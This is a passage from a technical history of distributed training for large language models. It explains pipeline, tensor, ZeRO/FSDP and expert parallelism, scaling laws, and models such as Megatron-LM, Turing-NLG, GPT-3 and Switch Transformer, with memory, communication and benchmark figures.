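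Stashing works poorly when memory is short, because it stores extra copies of the parameters. With four stages, the first stage holds up to three extra copies. In 32-bit training with an optimizer that keeps one running average, three copies double the usual 12 bytes per parameter. Huang and colleagues said this memory use prevented PipeDream from scaling to bigger models. GPipe avoids both the extra copies and the stale parameters, but it leaves chips idle some of the time.

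### Mesh-TensorFlow and T5

GPipe requires each layer to fit on one accelerator. *Mesh-TensorFlow* (Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) removed this limit with a language for splitting any array in a network. Each dimension of an array has a name, such as "batch" or "hidden". The user arranges the chips in a grid, called a mesh, and states which dimension to split along which side of the grid. Splitting "batch" gives data parallelism, and splitting "hidden", the units inside a layer, gives tensor parallelism. The software inserts the necessary communication between chips.

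For a pair of fully connected layers with d hidden units, a batch of b inputs and n chips, Shazeer and colleagues compare the time spent communicating with the time spent computing. Leaving out constant factors, the ratio is:

| Layout | Communication relative to computation |
|---|---|
| Batch split over n chips | n/b |
| Hidden units split over n chips | n/d |
| Batch split over r rows, hidden units over c columns | r/b + c/d |

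Under data parallelism, the batch has to grow with the number of chips to keep the ratio constant, while under tensor parallelism the layer has to grow instead. With a grid, doubling both the batch and the layer allows four times as many chips at the same ratio. This eases the batch-size limit on data parallelism if the developer wants a larger model.

Shazeer and colleagues split the transformer's vocabulary, attention heads and feed-forward hidden units. On a grid of 16 by 32 TPU v2 cores, they trained a language model with 4.9 billion parameters in 13 hours at over 50 percent of peak speed. Its perplexity on a standard billion-word benchmark was 24.0, or 23.5 after an adjustment for overconfidence, which was the best published result. Doubling the model from 2.5 to 4.9 billion parameters improved the unadjusted figure by only 0.1, probably because ten passes through the data led to overfitting.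 On a larger set of Wikipedia text, the same doubling reduced perplexity from 6.24 to 6.01.

Google used Mesh-TensorFlow again for T5, described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). T5 treats every language task as generating an output text from an input text. One stack of 24 layers processes the input, and another generates the output. The largest version had 11 billion parameters, a record for a dense model in October 2019. Google trained it on about a trillion tokens, over three times as many as it later took to train GPT-3.

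The T5 team tested how best to use four times as much computation on a model of 220 million parameters. Training it for four times as many steps raised its score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 71.4 to 74.7. Training a model four times as large for the original number of steps raised the score to 78.0. On most other tests the two options scored much closer together, and a mixture of both did about as well as the larger model.

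Models that were split in different ways also had different shapes. GPipe's transformers grew mainly in depth, reaching 1,663 layers in the capacity test, while Mesh-TensorFlow's grew wider inside each layer. T5 had a width of 1,024, the same as BERT-large, but its feed-forward blocks had 65,536 hidden units, 16 times the usual number for that width. The T5 team chose this shape because accelerators are most efficient at large matrix multiplications.

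### Megatron-LM

*Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) split transformer layers in much the same way as Mesh-TensorFlow, but without a new language or compiler. It added a few communication steps to an existing model in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks.

The feed-forward block multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a function called GeLU to each number in the result, then multiplies by a second matrix B:

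Y = GeLU(XA), Z = YB

If two GPUs shared this work and each held half the rows of A, each would compute only a partial sum for every number in XA. The GPUs would have to add these partial sums before applying GeLU, because GeLU of a sum differs from the sum of the GeLUs. The same is true of a simpler function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For the partial sums 3 and −2, applying this function to their total gives 1, but applying it to each and then adding gives 3.

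Megatron-LM therefore splits A by columns into A₁ and A₂. Each GPU computes complete numbers for its own half of the hidden units and can apply GeLU without communicating:

Y₁ = GeLU(XA₁), Y₂ = GeLU(XA₂)

It splits B by rows into B₁ and B₂, so that each GPU already has the half of Y that its rows need:

Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂

Only this last sum requires communication, which takes one all-reduce. The attention block works similarly. Each GPU handles complete attention heads, and the matrix that combines the heads is split by rows, which requires a second all-reduce.

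Like the forward pass, the backward pass needs two all-reduces per layer, one in each block. All GPUs receive the same input X to a block, but each can compute only the part of X's gradient that comes through its own columns, so an all-reduce adds up the parts. Rajbhandari and colleagues point out that full recomputation adds another two all-reduces per layer because it repeats the forward pass.

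Megatron-LM also splits the vocabulary table across the GPUs. It combines the final multiplication with the error calculation, so the GPUs exchange only a few numbers per position instead of a score for each of about 51,000 possible tokens.

### Megatron-LM's speed and results

Shoeybi and colleagues took as their baseline a model with 1.2 billion parameters on a single V100, which ran at 39 trillion operations per second, or 30 percent of the GPU's peak. They then trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100s, divided into 64 groups of eight. Each group held one copy of the model and worked on different examples. Together the GPUs reached 15.1 quadrillion operations per second, which is 76 percent of what 512 GPUs would achieve at the baseline speed and about 23 percent of their combined peak.

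Splitting layers is less effective at speeding up a model that already fits on one GPU. With the batch size fixed, the 1.2-billion-parameter model ran 1.64 times as fast on two GPUs as on one, and only 2.98 times as fast on eight. The pieces of each matrix become too small to keep a GPU busy, and communication takes up more of the time.

The full run had 300,000 steps and covered about 157 billion tokens. At the reported speed it would have taken about nine days. Shoeybi and colleagues compared three sizes of model on WikiText103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage:

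| Model | WikiText103 perplexity (lower is better) | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 19.3 | 45.2% |
| 2.5 billion | 12.8 | 61.7% |
| 8.3 billion | 10.8 | 66.5% |
| Previous best | 15.8 | 63.2% |

Up to 10.8 percent of the eight-word sequences in the WikiText103 test set also occurred in the model's training data, though 9.1 percent already occur in the benchmark's own training set. For LAMBADA, the overlap was at most 1.4 percent.

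To benefit from greater size, models like BERT needed a change in design as well as the extra memory gained by splitting them over several chips. Earlier researchers had found that enlarging BERT beyond 336 million parameters made it worse. Shoeybi and colleagues rearranged the normalization steps and the connections that carry a layer's input past it, and results then improved steadily as the model grew to 3.9 billion parameters.

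### The limit of one server

Tensor parallelism sends much more data than a pipeline. Let b be the number of sequences in a micro-batch, s their length in tokens and h the width of the model. A pipeline sends bsh numbers from one stage to the next in each direction. With tensor parallelism over t GPUs, every all-reduce covers an array of that size, so by the ring formula each GPU sends 2bsh(t − 1)/t numbers. Narayanan and colleagues therefore put the total for four all-reduces at

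8bsh(t − 1)/t per layer

The 8.3-billion-parameter model had 72 layers and a width of 3,072, and it was trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. A pipeline using 16-bit numbers would pass 6.3 MB per sequence in each direction between neighbouring stages. With tensor parallelism over eight GPUs, each GPU sends 66 MB per layer for each sequence, or about 4.8 GB for the whole model, including the two extra all-reduces per layer for recomputation.

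This was manageable inside NVIDIA's DGX-2 servers, which link 16 V100s at 300 GB per second. At that speed, 4.8 GB takes 0.016 seconds, a small part of the 0.33 seconds that a group of GPUs needed for each sequence. A link between servers carried 12.5 GB per second, so sending the same data over one would take 0.38 seconds, longer than the GPUs had needed for the whole sequence.

Rajbhandari and colleagues used Megatron-LM to run a model with 40 billion parameters, splitting each layer across two DGX-2 servers. The model states alone need 640 GB, and one DGX-2 has 512 GB of GPU memory. Each V100 ran at about 5 trillion operations per second, less than 5 percent of its peak and about an eighth of the speed in NVIDIA's single-GPU baseline. They put the practical limit of Megatron-LM at 16 to 20 billion parameters.

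ZeRO (2020), by Rajbhandari and colleagues, presented a rival system, but Shoeybi and colleagues, who developed Megatron-LM, described about the same limit. They wrote that models above 16 billion parameters would need more memory than the 16 GPUs of one server provide. They suggested splitting layers within a server and placing different layers on different servers, a combination that NVIDIA put into practice in 2021.

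## 2020: dividing the optimizer's memory, and the jump to 175 billion parameters

Between February and May 2020, the size of the largest dense model rose from 11 billion to 175 billion parameters. Microsoft's Turing-NLG (17 billion) came first and relied on ZeRO, a method that removes duplicate model states from data parallelism. OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion) followed three months later. OpenAI described a different way of splitting the model and chose the size partly because of its own measurements of how prediction error falls as models grow.

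### The three stages of ZeRO

In plain data parallelism, 64 GPUs hold 64 identical copies of the model states. Rajbhandari and colleagues pointed out that a GPU needs most of this data only briefly. It uses the optimizer's averages only during the update, and a layer's parameters only while it is computing that layer. ZeRO therefore gives each GPU a share of the model states to look after. It has three stages, and each one includes the stages before it:

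1. Stage 1 divides the optimizer's data, which takes up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter. Each of n GPUs stores the 32-bit parameters and Adam's averages for one nth of the model and updates only that part. The GPUs then send one another the new 16-bit parameters, so that each has the full set again.
2. Stage 2 also divides the gradients. When the backward pass has finished a layer, the GPUs add up its gradients and deliver each sum only to the GPU that will use it. The other GPUs free the memory.
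3. Stage 3 also divides the 16-bit parameters. The GPUs fetch each layer's parameters from one another just before computing the layer and discard them afterwards.

For a model with N parameters, the model states on each GPU take up the following memory, with 7.5 billion parameters as the example:

| Method | Bytes per GPU | 4 GPUs | 64 GPUs | 1,024 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | 16N | 120 GB | 120 GB | 120 GB |
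| Stage 1 | 4N + 12N/n | 52.5 GB | 31.4 GB | 30.1 GB |
| Stage 2 | 2N + 14N/n | 41.3 GB | 16.6 GB | 15.1 GB |
| Stage 3 | 16N/n | 30 GB | 1.9 GB | 0.12 GB |

With 64 GPUs, stage 1 shrinks the optimizer's 90 GB to 1.4 GB per GPU but leaves 30 GB of 16-bit parameters and gradients on every one. Stage 2 leaves only the 15 GB of parameters undivided. On 32 GB chips, stage 1 can therefore hold at most 8 billion parameters and stage 2 at most 16 billion, however many GPUs are used. Stage 3 has no such limit, because each GPU's share keeps shrinking as the number of GPUs grows.

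### Why only the third stage adds communication

The half of the ring all-reduce that does the summing is called reduce-scatter, and the half that passes the finished chunks around is called all-gather. Each half moves about N numbers through each GPU, for a total of about 2N per training step.

Stages 1 and 2 update the parameters between the reduce-scatter and the all-gather. After the reduce-scatter, each GPU has the summed gradients for its own share of the parameters, which is all it needs to update them. The all-gather then distributes the updated parameters instead of the summed gradients. A model has as many parameters as gradients, so the total communication volume is still 2N.

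In stage 3, the GPUs need one all-gather for the forward pass and another for the backward pass, since they discard the parameters in between. With the reduce-scatter for the gradients, the total is 3N, or 50 percent more. The GPUs need not distribute the new parameters after the update, because they gather them in the next forward pass anyway. For the model with 7.5 billion parameters in 16-bit numbers, each GPU moves about 45 GB per step instead of 30 GB.

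Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, derives memory and communication requirements from a description of where each tensor (array of numbers) is stored. A tensor of s bytes takes s bytes per device if every device has a copy, and s/n if n devices divide it. If they divide it but reassemble it for use, each device also needs room for one complete layer, which for GPT-3 would be about 3.6 GB. Under these rules, stage 3 for a model with 70 billion parameters on eight devices would need 140 GB of model states per device instead of 1,120 GB, but 368 GB of communication per step instead of 245 GB. Eight 80 GB chips would still not have enough memory.

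Mehta checked the rules against ZeRO's published formulas, not measured runs, so the agreement confirms the calculations but provides little evidence about speed. Mehta concludes that dividing the gradients halves their communication, but this leaves out the all-gather of updated parameters, which Rajbhandari and colleagues count.

### Activations, buffers and gaps

Even with all three stages of ZeRO, each GPU computes whole layers on its own examples and has to store the activations. Rajbhandari and colleagues therefore combined ZeRO with tensor parallelism for their largest models and added three other ways to save memory.

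With tensor parallelism as in Megatron-LM, each GPU that shares a layer stores a full copy of the layer's input. Rajbhandari and colleagues also divided these stored inputs among the GPUs, which reassembled them for the backward pass. For a model with 100 billion parameters split 16 ways, this reduced the memory for stored inputs from about 33 GB to 2 GB per GPU and increased tensor parallelism's communication by less than 10 percent. The GPUs could also move the remaining 2 GB to the server's main memory, though this usually slowed training.

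They also kept the buffers that collect gradients for communication at a constant size. Existing software used one buffer for the whole model, which takes 12 GB for 3 billion parameters in 32-bit numbers. Finally, they reserved contiguous blocks of memory for long-lived data, because short-lived data leaves gaps around it when deleted. In extreme cases, runs had failed because no free block was large enough, even though over 30 percent of the memory was free.

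### What Microsoft ran, and what it only calculated

Microsoft released ZeRO as part of DeepSpeed, an open-source library for PyTorch. The February 2020 version contained only stage 1, and stage 2 followed in May. The largest models that ran without any splitting of layers came reasonably close to what the memory formulas allow on 32 GB GPUs:

| Method | Maximum by formula, 64 GPUs | Largest model run |
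|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | 2 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Stage 1 | 7.6 billion | 6.2 billion |
| Stage 2 | 14.4 billion | 13 billion (on 128 GPUs) |
| Stage 3 | 128 billion | Not yet implemented |

The 13-billion-parameter model was larger than T5, the record holder at the start of the year. Researchers could train a model of this size without rewriting it. Microsoft's announcement of the May release, *ZeRO-2 & DeepSpeed*, reports an average speed of 37 trillion operations per second per GPU for models of 2 to 13 billion parameters, which is 30 percent of the V100's peak.

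For larger models, Rajbhandari and colleagues used stage 2 across servers and tensor parallelism within each server. On 400 V100s, a model with 100 billion parameters ran at over 38 trillion operations per second per GPU, or 15 quadrillion (15 petaFLOP/s) in total. This was up to ten times as fast as Megatron-LM alone.

The two systems used different batch sizes in this comparison. Megatron-LM had to split each layer over 128 GPUs in eight servers, which left room for a total batch of only 6 sequences. With ZeRO, 16 GPUs could share a copy of the model, and the total batch was 800 sequences. Saving memory therefore increased speed in two ways. It kept tensor parallelism on the fast links inside a server, and it gave each GPU more work per step. The second effect also explains why training speed for a 60-billion-parameter model more than doubled when the number of GPUs doubled. Dividing the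 model states among more GPUs left each one with room for more examples.

The ZeRO paper's trillion-parameter figure is a calculation for stage 3. The model states would take 16 TB, or 15.6 GB on each of 1,024 GPUs. To estimate the training time, Rajbhandari and colleagues started from BERT-large, which NVIDIA had trained in 67 minutes on 1,024 V100s. A trillion-parameter model needs about 3,000 times as much arithmetic per example, so training on the same number of examples would take 140 days. They expected a model that large to need more data and longer sequences, which would extend training to over a year. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) later extended the method to memory outside the GPU.

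### FSDP, the later standard form

Facebook (2021) released its own version of stage 3, called Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), in a library named FairScale, and PyTorch later built FSDP into its main library. FSDP was attractive partly because it was simple. The GPUs divide the storage of the model, but each still does all the computation for its own examples, so FSDP works with many kinds of network.

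In *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues called FSDP's second version the "workhorse" for training dense and mixture-of-experts models on hundreds to thousands of GPUs. Its communication still slows training in ways that the number of bytes sent does not measure. GPUs exchange parameters as one long row of numbers but compute with separate matrices, and copying between the two layouts took 6.4 percent of each training step for a 70-billion-parameter model. Communication also occupies parts of the GPU that would otherwise do arithmetic. Wang and colleagues removed most of this overhead, which shortened training steps by up to 27 percent on 64 GPUs.

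Such overhead is relatively larger for sparse models because it grows with the total number of parameters, all of which the GPUs have to exchange, while the useful arithmetic grows with the number of active parameters. According to *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes a PyTorch training system, FSDP is often sufficient by itself up to about 512 GPUs. Beyond that, the delay in each exchange grows with the number of GPUs, and developers add tensor or pipeline parallelism. NVIDIA found in 2021 that such combinations were faster than stage 3 for very large models.

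### Turing-NLG

Turing-NLG was the first record-size model trained with ZeRO. It has 78 layers and a width of 4,256. Microsoft's February 2020 announcement, *Turing-NLG*, describes training on V100s in DGX-2 servers, with each layer split over four GPUs using Megatron-LM's method.

In this model, stage 1 can replace some of the tensor parallelism. With tensor parallelism alone, dividing the 17 billion parameters over 16 GPUs leaves 17 GB of model states on each. Dividing them over only four would leave 68 GB, far too much for a V100. But 256 GPUs form 64 groups of four, and stage 1 divides the optimizer's data among those groups. Each GPU then holds about 17 GB for parameters and gradients and less than 1 GB for the optimizer, so the total is almost the same as with a 16-way split.

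Splitting each layer fewer ways gives every GPU larger matrices and reduces communication. Microsoft reported that training was three times as fast, and that 256 GPUs could handle a batch of 512 sequences, for which Megatron-LM alone needed 1,024 GPUs. Megatron-LM could not have run Turing-NLG itself with a 16-way split, because the model's 28 attention heads do not divide evenly among 16 GPUs.

Two Microsoft sources differ on how much of ZeRO the run used. *ZeRO & DeepSpeed*, which announced the February release, credits stage 1, while the revised ZeRO paper of May 2020 credits the system that also divides gradients. The memory calculation above suggests that stage 1 was enough.

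Microsoft trained Turing-NLG for 300,000 steps on about 157 billion tokens, the same as NVIDIA's 8.3-billion-parameter model. At the reported 41.4 trillion operations per second per GPU, this would take 256 GPUs roughly three weeks. Turing-NLG had a perplexity of 10.2 on WikiText103, compared with 10.8 for NVIDIA's model, and an accuracy of 68.0 percent on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, compared with 66.5 percent.

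*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* recounts that some researchers took the small gain on LAMBADA as a sign that enlarging models and datasets by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward", but OpenAI had evidence to the contrary.

### The scaling laws

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements of how a language model's loss depends on its size, training data and training compute. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. The team trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the vocabulary table, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

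When only one of the three quantities limited the model, the loss fell as a power law in that quantity. For the number of parameters N, the law is

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

where N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95. The other two laws have the same form with different exponents:

| Limiting quantity | Exponent | Change in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
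| Parameters | 0.076 | −16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | −20% |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | −11% |

These exponents alone do not show how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and longer training. For that, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss of a model with N parameters after S training steps:

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited training. With fixed compute and batch size, a model that is 1 percent larger gets about 1 percent fewer steps, which lowers the first term by 0.077 percent and raises the second by 0.76 percent. The two effects cancel when the second term is about a tenth of the first, so training should stop when the loss is still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach.

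To keep this ratio, a model ten times as large needs only about 1.26 times as many steps. The critical batch size, beyond which more examples per step bring diminishing returns, also grows as the loss falls, roughly as N^0.37. Training compute is proportional to parameters × batch size × steps, which gives

C ∝ N^(1 + 0.37 + 0.10) = N^1.47, so N ∝ C^0.68

The measured exponents were close to this:

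N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

Here D is the number of training tokens. With ten times as much compute, developers should therefore train a model about five times as large on only about twice as much data. They usually trained smaller models for longer. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that instead of training a model to within 2 percent of its eventual loss, developers could reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute by training a model 2.7 times as large.

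This advice increased the need for distributed training in two ways. Larger models had to be split across more chips, and Kaplan and colleagues called for further research on how to split them. The best number of training steps hardly grew with compute (as C^0.03), so most of the additional data could go into larger batches. More chips could process these batches in parallel, so a larger run did not have to take much longer.

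The shape of a model had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 reached a loss within 3 percent of the loss of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Developers could therefore choose a shape that was easy to divide among chips.

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory that explained their scaling laws, and GPT-3 was over 100 times as large as their largest model. They also showed that the laws must eventually fail, because if models are scaled up as they recommended, the training data grows too slowly to keep pace with the predicted loss, which falls below the minimum that the law for data gives for that much data. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaFLOP/s-days of compute (a petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day), though these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. In 2022, DeepMind's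 Chinchilla study revised the recommended balance between parameters and data.

### GPT-3

All ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which cites their analysis as the reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than usual. GPT-3 has 16 times as many parameters as T5, but OpenAI trained it on less than a third as many tokens. At 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 was still smaller than the formula's optimum for its training compute. For about 3,600 petaFLOP/s-days, the fitted law gives an optimum of roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the correction for batch size.

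OpenAI trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. It used V100 GPUs in part of a cluster that Microsoft provided. It split the larger models both within each matrix multiplication and across layers, which amounts to tensor and pipeline parallelism. It placed the parts to limit traffic between nodes, and chose each model's exact shape partly to spread the work evenly over the GPUs. It chose batch sizes by measuring the gradient noise scale during training, and used 0.5 million tokens for the smallest model and 3.2 million for the largest.

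In this account of the training process, OpenAI named neither its software nor the number of GPUs. Patterson and colleagues gave the figure of 10,000 V100s a year later. OpenAI also did not mention dividing the optimizer's data, so there is no good evidence that GPT-3 depended on ZeRO, even though it ran on Microsoft's hardware.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | V100s | How the model was split | LAMBADA accuracy |
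|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion | 157 billion | 512 | Within layers, 8 ways | 66.5% |
| Turing-NLG | 17 billion | 157 billion | 256 | Within layers, 4 ways, plus ZeRO | 68.0% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 10,000 | Within layers and by layers | 76.2% |

With a few worked examples in its input, GPT-3 scored 86.4 percent on LAMBADA. Some of the test passages had appeared in its training data, but OpenAI's analysis found that this made a negligible difference. Also with worked examples, GPT-3 scored 71.2 percent on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, compared with 50.1 percent for a version of T5 that Google had trained specifically for the task. On Natural Questions, which tests finer details from Wikipedia, T5 scored 34.5 percent and GPT-3 scored 29.9 percent. Across OpenAI's models, the loss continued to follow the power law for another two orders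 of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure.

Microsoft announced that it had run a 170-billion-parameter model in the same month that OpenAI published GPT-3, so by then at least two systems could run a model of this size. The two systems differed far more in number of chips than in model size. Microsoft's 400 GPUs, at a combined 15 petaFLOP/s, would have needed at least eight months to train GPT-3, while OpenAI's 10,000 GPUs took 15 days.

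## 2017 to 2022: trillions of parameters through sparse layers, lookup tables and off-chip memory

GPT-3's 175 billion parameters were a record only for dense models. Between 2017 and 2022, developers reported models with up to 174 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many. None of them is known to have used as much training compute as GPT-3. A model does almost no arithmetic for parameters it doesn't use on a given input, so developers could raise the total by adding experts or lookup tables, and by storing parameters in cheaper memory outside the accelerators.

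### How a layer routes tokens

In a transformer, a mixture-of-experts layer takes the place of a feed-forward block. It contains n experts, each a feed-forward block with its own parameters, and a small network called the gate, which chooses among them. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, developed the version on which later systems built, including recent sparse models such as Trinity Large. For a token x, the layer's output is

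y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and Gᵢ(x) is its weight. The gate sets the weights as follows:

1. It multiplies x by a matrix to get one score for each expert, and adds some random noise.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and gives every other expert a weight of zero.
3. It turns the remaining scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e^score.

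The layer skips all experts with a weight of zero. If k is 2 and four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two get zero. With 4,000 experts instead of four, the layer would have about a thousand times as many parameters, but each token would still pass through only two experts.

The gate learns from the same gradients as the rest of the network, but without correction it tends to favour a few experts. Experts chosen early get more training, improve, and are then sent still more tokens. In a test with 256 experts, the busiest one received 17.8 times the average load, and the model's perplexity was 39.8. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, which reduced the busiest expert's load to 1.14 times the average and the perplexity to 35.6.

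Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used a simpler penalty:

αn(f₁P₁ + … + fₙPₙ)

In this formula, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the gate assigns to it, and α is 0.01. If tokens and probabilities are spread evenly across the n experts, every f and P equals 1/n and the penalty is α. If the gate sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the penalty is n times as high.

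Some imbalance always remains, and TPU programs need arrays of fixed size. Each expert therefore has room for a set number of tokens:

expert capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 1,024 tokens, 8 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can take 160 tokens, compared with an even share of 128. Once an expert is full, further tokens sent to it skip it and pass to the next layer unchanged. A higher factor means fewer tokens skip their expert, but it uses more memory and computation on unfilled places. In the experiments by Fedus and colleagues, usually less than 1 percent of tokens skipped their expert.

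### Experts on different chips

If every chip held all the experts, memory would soon run out. Each expert would also receive too few tokens for the accelerator to process efficiently. When each token is sent to k of n experts, a batch of b tokens gives each expert only about kb/n.

Expert parallelism solves both problems by placing different experts on different chips, while every chip keeps a full copy of the other layers. With d chips, each expert receives tokens from all their batches, or about kbd/n. For 256 experts, k = 4 and 1,024 tokens per chip, that is 16 tokens per expert on one chip and 256 on 16 chips. A forward pass through the layer has four steps:

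1. Each chip runs the gate on its own tokens.
2. The chips send every token to the chips that hold its experts. In this exchange, called all-to-all, each chip has different data for every other chip.
3. The experts process the tokens they have received.
4. A second all-to-all returns the results.

The number of experts can then grow with the number of chips while the memory needed on each chip stays the same. Communication does become slower. Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *GShard*, analysed this for Google's TPUs, which form a two-dimensional grid. If each of D chips sends a fixed amount of data, the total is proportional to D. Each piece travels across about √D links, and the number of links is also proportional to D, so

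time for all-to-all ∝ D × √D / D = √D

In their measurements, with one TPU core per expert, a 16-fold increase in experts, from 128 to 2,048, made a mixture-of-experts layer and its neighbouring transformer layer take 1.7 times as long in total. The exchange's share of that time rose from 16 to 36 percent.

### The 137-billion-parameter model of 2017

Shazeer and colleagues placed a mixture-of-experts layer between two LSTM layers. Their largest model had 131,072 experts and 137.7 billion parameters. Each word used only about 9.7 million of those parameters, not counting the vocabulary tables.

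They trained it on 128 NVIDIA K40 GPUs with one pass through 100 billion words of news. They did not report the training time, but at the speed they measured, the arithmetic outside the output layer would take about 42 hours. To fit a billion parameters on each GPU, they recomputed the experts' activations instead of storing them and reduced the memory used by the Adam optimizer. They dropped Adam's average of the gradient and stored its average of the squared gradient as only one number per row and one per column of each matrix.

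A dense model with nearly the same arithmetic per word had a perplexity of 47.0. Adding experts lowered this to 28.9 at 68.9 billion parameters, but the 137.7-billion-parameter model was slightly worse, at 29.2. Shazeer and colleagues suggested that it was too sparse. Each GPU also ran this model at about a quarter of its speed on the dense model, probably because the team had not enlarged the batch to match the number of GPUs.

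More training data made extra experts more useful. Models with 17 and 69 billion parameters had the same perplexity after training on 10 billion words, but the larger model had lower perplexity after 100 billion. Shazeer and colleagues said their goal was to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words.

### GShard

Google's GShard is software for splitting a model across many chips. The developer writes the model as if it would run on one huge chip and marks how to divide a few important arrays. The compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chips, works out how to divide the rest. It produces one program for all the chips, so compiling takes about the same time for thousands of chips as for a few.

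Lepikhin and colleagues used GShard to train transformers that translate 100 languages into English. Every second feed-forward block was a mixture-of-experts layer that sent each token to at most two experts. The largest model had 600 billion parameters, of which about 1.5 billion were active, and trained for four days on 2,048 TPU v3 cores (1,024 chips). All the multilingual models in this table processed about a trillion tokens:

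| Model | Parameters | TPU core-years | Average BLEU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dense models, one per language | 0.4 billion each | 29 | 30.8 |
| Dense, 96 layers | 2.3 billion | 235.5 | 36.9 |
| 128 experts per layer, 12 layers | 12.5 billion | 1.9 | 36.7 |
| 512 experts, 12 layers | 50 billion | 4.9 | 40.0 |
| 2,048 experts, 12 layers | 200 billion | 7.5 | 41.3 |
| 512 experts, 36 layers | 150 billion | 15.5 | 43.7 |
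| 2,048 experts, 36 layers | 600 billion | 22.4 | 44.3 |

The largest sparse model scored 7.4 points higher than the dense multilingual model and took less than a tenth of the chip time. Sparsity explains only part of this saving, because the dense model had about 1.5 times as many active parameters and so needed only about 1.5 times as much arithmetic. The dense model, which Google had trained with GPipe, its pipeline system from 2018, must also have used its chips much less efficiently.

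Adding experts brought diminishing returns. With 36 layers, quadrupling the parameters from 150 to 600 billion added only 0.6 points. Tripling the number of layers helped more, and the 150-billion-parameter model with 36 layers beat the 200-billion-parameter model with 12. Extra experts helped most with languages that had plenty of training data. For the rarest languages, the dense model did better than the smallest sparse one, although their average scores were almost equal.

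Lepikhin and colleagues also ran a 60-layer version with a trillion parameters, but they left out its results because of numerical instability.

### Switch Transformer

Fedus and colleagues found that the gate could learn while sending each token to a single expert, although Shazeer and colleagues had assumed that it must compare at least two. Using one expert instead of two halves the experts' work and reduces communication. On 32 TPU cores, a small Switch model reached a set quality level in 63 hours, compared with 69 hours for the best version with two experts per token and 131 hours for a dense model with 0.7 billion parameters.

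Sparse models were prone to instability in 16-bit arithmetic, and Google had trained GShard's main models entirely in 32 bits. Fedus and colleagues used 32-bit numbers only inside the gate. This made training stable, and it ran at nearly full 16-bit speed because the chips still exchanged only 16-bit numbers.

The largest model, Switch-C, had 2,048 experts in every layer and 1.57 trillion parameters, about 1.5 billion of them active. It used expert parallelism without splitting any matrices. Patterson and colleagues report that it trained for 27 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips.

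Fedus and colleagues compared Switch-C with a dense version of T5 that had 11 billion parameters and needed seven times as much arithmetic per sequence. With the same computing budget, Switch-C reached a given perplexity four times as fast.

Fedus and colleagues also trained Switch-XXL, which has 395 billion parameters and uses as much arithmetic per sequence as the dense T5. After 500,000 steps, the losses were 1.095 for T5, 1.043 for Switch-C and 1.008 for Switch-XXL. But Switch-XXL was sometimes unstable, and they did not complete its planned training.

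A lower loss did not always lead to better results on other tasks. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, Switch-C scored 87.7 and Switch-XXL 89.6, even though Switch-C has four times as many parameters. A partly trained Switch-XXL beat T5 on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA (47.5 against 42.9) but not on the language-understanding tests of SuperGLUE (87.5 against 89.3). The comparison somewhat favors T5, which had trained on about twice as much text. Still, the results suggest that additional experts help a model store facts more than they help it reason.

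### M6-10T

In October 2021 the Chinese company Alibaba reported a model with 10 trillion parameters, trained in about ten days on 512 V100s. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *M6-10T*, describe a 48-layer transformer with 10,240 experts in each layer. They trained it in two stages:

1. All 48 layers shared one set of parameters, which cut the number to store to roughly 210 billion. This fitted on 256 GPUs, and each step took 14 seconds.
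2. They copied the shared parameters into 48 separate layers and trained these independently. The model now needed all 512 GPUs and the servers' main memory, and each step took 180 seconds.

The run had 15,000 steps. Given a total of ten days, the step times imply that only about 4,000 of the steps were at full size, and that these took more than eight days. For most of the steps, the model had about a fiftieth of its final number of parameters.

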